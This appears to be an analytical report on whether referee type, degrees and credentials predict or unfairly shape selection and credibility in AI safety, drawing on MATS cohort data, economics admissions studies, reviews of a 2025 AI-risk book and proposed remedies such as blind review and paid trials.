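MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examines whether the same references predicted how well fellows did in the program. It uses mentors' ratings, out of 10, of 86 fellows from the previous cohort.

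| Where the referee worked | Applicants, cohort 10.0 | Share ranked by a mentor | Fellows, cohort 9.0 | Average rating compared with other fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 32 | +0.33 |
| Government or policy | 147 | 12.2% | 5 | −0.15 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 40 | −0.49 |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 21 | −0.33 |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 9 | +0.52 |
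| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 5 | −0.31 |

MATS fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings. But for the 59 fellows with complete records, reviewers' scores explained 18% of the variation in ratings, and adding the type of referee did not raise that figure. Reviewers had already scored motivation to work on AI safety, which may cover much of what they would learn from such a reference.

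Fellows with a referee from academic AI got lower ratings, although applicants with such referees were more likely than average to be selected. Selectors could have produced this pattern by letting a professor's reference make up for weaknesses elsewhere in an application, so it doesn't show that these references are worthless.

Mentors could read the references before they ranked applicants, so a familiar referee may have improved an applicant's chances. The analyst recommends making it more obvious to mentors which applicants have a referee at an AI safety organisation, because this is the "cheapest possible" sign that a person is already in the field. On this evidence, the change would make selection harder for newcomers without helping mentors choose better fellows. But the evidence covers only 59 people from one cohort, and a larger group might show some benefit.

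Knowing the field's opinions can also help applicants. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score out of 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matches a reference ordering. Elsewhere in the analysis, MATS calls this a cheap and effective screen. But regular readers of the field's forums can probably guess the expected order, and an able outsider may lose marks for an unusual but well-reasoned opinion.

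### Referees in economics

Much larger figures on references come from economics. The working paper *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,320 applications to a top PhD programme between 2013 and 2019. It combined applicants' results on the GRE, a standard entrance exam, into one score, and referees' ratings and letters into another. In the paper's model, an applicant with average scores on both had about a 13% chance of getting into any top-ten programme. That chance rose to 25% with an exam score one standard deviation higher, and to 32% with a referees' score one standard deviation higher.

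Who wrote the letters also mattered. The economists classed a referee as prolific if the data contained that person's letters for at least two applicants. Among applicants with the same scores and similar backgrounds, the odds of admission were about 4.4 times as high for those with three prolific referees as for those with none.

Prolific referees seem to deserve some of this influence, because their ratings followed applicants' exam results more closely. They were also more eminent, as 54% of referees who wrote five or more letters were in the top tenth of a widely used ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one. If committees had simply favoured applicants with well-connected referees, those applicants should have done worse when they later looked for jobs. Bai and colleagues found no sign of this, but other well-connected economists decide who gets those jobs and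 could be favouring the same applicants for the same reason.

Only a limited number of professors can write such letters, and students at famous colleges have better access to those professors. Among applicants from "Ivy Plus" colleges (the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago), 48% had three prolific referees and 4% had none. Among American men in the sample, the figures were 31% and 16%. An employer that replaces degrees with references may therefore still favour graduates of famous colleges.

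An Ivy Plus degree had a larger effect than individual achievement only on later jobs, and only by a small margin, although the paper's summary states the finding without this limit. The degree multiplied the odds of a professorship at a top-ten department by 1.98, compared with 1.93 for one standard deviation on the referees' score and 1.67 for one on the exam score. Only 52 of 2,456 people got such a job, so the first two figures are too close to tell apart. For admission to a PhD programme, one standard deviation on the referees' score mattered more than the degree. Ivy Plus colleges are also highly selective, so committees may learn something about ability from the degree that the two scores miss.

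AI safety is much smaller than economics, so even fewer people can compare one newcomer with many others. Employers have good reason to trust these people, but a capable newcomer who has never met any of them is at a disadvantage.

References can also be unfair to people who do have them. Marginal Revolution's *Letters of recommendation* (2024) quotes a study of 6,400 letters for economics and finance graduates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, and letters for Asian candidates were notably less positive. Referees were less likely to recommend candidates from any of these groups to top departments, even after the researchers accounted for other features of the letters. Candidates' records might explain part of these differences, but an employer that relies on references will also reproduce any prejudice in them.

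### Do outsiders care about degrees?

People who never hire researchers also have to decide whether to believe them. Readers faced that decision with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky never attended college, but reviewers who disliked the book mostly objected to things other than his education.

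Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman review *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, came closest to attacking Yudkowsky's education. Watkins wrote that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and mentioned that he left mainstream schooling after burning out at 11, but most of the review is about his fear of death, his fiction and the company he keeps. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book's evidence.

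Shariatmadari's Guardian article, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. It also said that the book's authors don't represent the scientific consensus, but that people can be overconfident and still be right. The book was discussed in policy circles too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran a long review by Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which addresses the argument itself.

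There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an official rejected a safety argument because its author had no degree. This is only weak evidence that officials don't care about degrees, because they rarely publish their reasons for ignoring someone.

Journalists introduce people by their credentials, often awards or past employers. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) recommended LeCun's advice to readers worried about AI, and mentioned his Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and his 40 years in the field. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* shows a Fox News programme describing Jacob Coxon as a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher in September 2026, when he warned that AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. A degree in an unrelated subject can also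 serve as a credential. Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, tells listeners that Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has a Harvard PhD in evolutionary biology.

Working at an AI company can also make people suspicious of someone's motives. Bender and Hanna, two critics of the industry quoted by Religion News Service, accept that some people who warn about AI are sincere but think others do it to attract investment or research funding. An academic with no stake in a company can more easily answer that charge.

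Credentials may also draw people's attention without persuading them. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer looked forward to the book because respected AI researchers had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. The reviewer hoped it would clearly explain the experts' concern and was disappointed.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that all that matters about the book is whether its central claim is correct. This is right logically, since Yudkowsky's schooling can't make a valid argument invalid. But a minister with no training in machine learning can't check the argument and has to rely on something else.

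Credentials don't settle this question, because the best-qualified people disagree. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both take the risk of extinction seriously. A non-expert could instead look at the balance of opinion among specialists or at an author's past predictions, but predictions are easy to select unfairly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* judged Yudkowsky by his record, but its author later conceded that the examples didn't adequately support the main claim and that readers should have been told how they were chosen.

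### Which remedies have people tried?

The most direct remedy is to hide applicants' names and universities during marking. Epoch AI does this in its first round but hasn't published any results. Hiding these details might only move the advantage elsewhere. Bai and colleagues' theory predicts that if committees stop seeing exam scores, they will give more weight to references and the applicant's college. Similarly, an employer that hides the university but not the referee's name may rely more on the referee. Hiding the referee's name too would remove useful information, because some referees are better judges than others.

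Publishing the criteria helps applicants who have no friends in the field to explain them. MATS found that its summer 2026 selection implicitly penalised text that seemed to be written by AI, and its analyst recommended a more explicit policy. But some criteria stop being useful once published. If MATS published its preferred ranking of AI risks, any applicant could copy it.

MATS has also tried marking applications centrally, starting with a partial central review for cohort 9.0, according to its *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. Mentors' average ratings stayed about the same. The change could still have made selection fairer, but MATS hasn't reported whether applicants without contacts did better under it.

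METR, FAR.AI and Epoch AI pay candidates for some tests or trials. This should help people who can't afford to work unpaid, but none of the three has published figures on who completes them. Paying also gives employers a reason to invite fewer people. If 200 applicants each spend five hours on a test at $50 an hour, the employer pays them $50,000, plus the cost of marking.

The best evidence for accepting equivalent proof of ability comes from Colombia. The government introduced a national exam at the end of college, so that strong students from lesser-known universities could show employers what they knew. Research cited by Bai and colleagues found that a degree from an elite programme then mattered less in the job market. A public, supervised test of research engineering might have a similar effect in AI safety, but it would have to be updated to stay too hard for AI models.

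Employers could also make references easier to get. Quartz's *For non-white young people, a letter of recommendation can be surprisingly powerful* describes a New York study in which about 8,000 participants in a summer jobs programme received letters based on their supervisors' answers to a survey. They were 4.5% more likely to have a job the following year. But Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2023) concluded in *Varying Impacts of Letters of Recommendation on College Admissions* that asking more Berkeley applicants for letters wouldn't meaningfully change which undergraduates got in. A letter may help most when the reader has little other information, as with a teenager looking for a first or second job.

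Outside peer review is the remedy most likely to help with public credibility. Suppose 30% of arguments by people with PhDs are sound, compared with 10% of arguments by people without them, and a reviewer judges any argument correctly nine times out of ten. A minister who can't assess the arguments has good reason to prefer those by people with PhDs.

| What the minister knows | Chance the argument is sound, author with a PhD | Chance the argument is sound, author without |
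|---|---|---|
| Only the author's education | 30% | 10% |
| One reviewer approved it | 79% | 50% |
| Two independent reviewers approved it | 97% | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a degree can still matter after one review and matter much less after two. AI safety researchers can already get such reviews from the main machine-learning conferences, where reviewers don't normally see authors' names. The second review reduces the degree's relevance this much only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers who learned about AI risk from the same forum as the author may both miss an objection that the author also missed.
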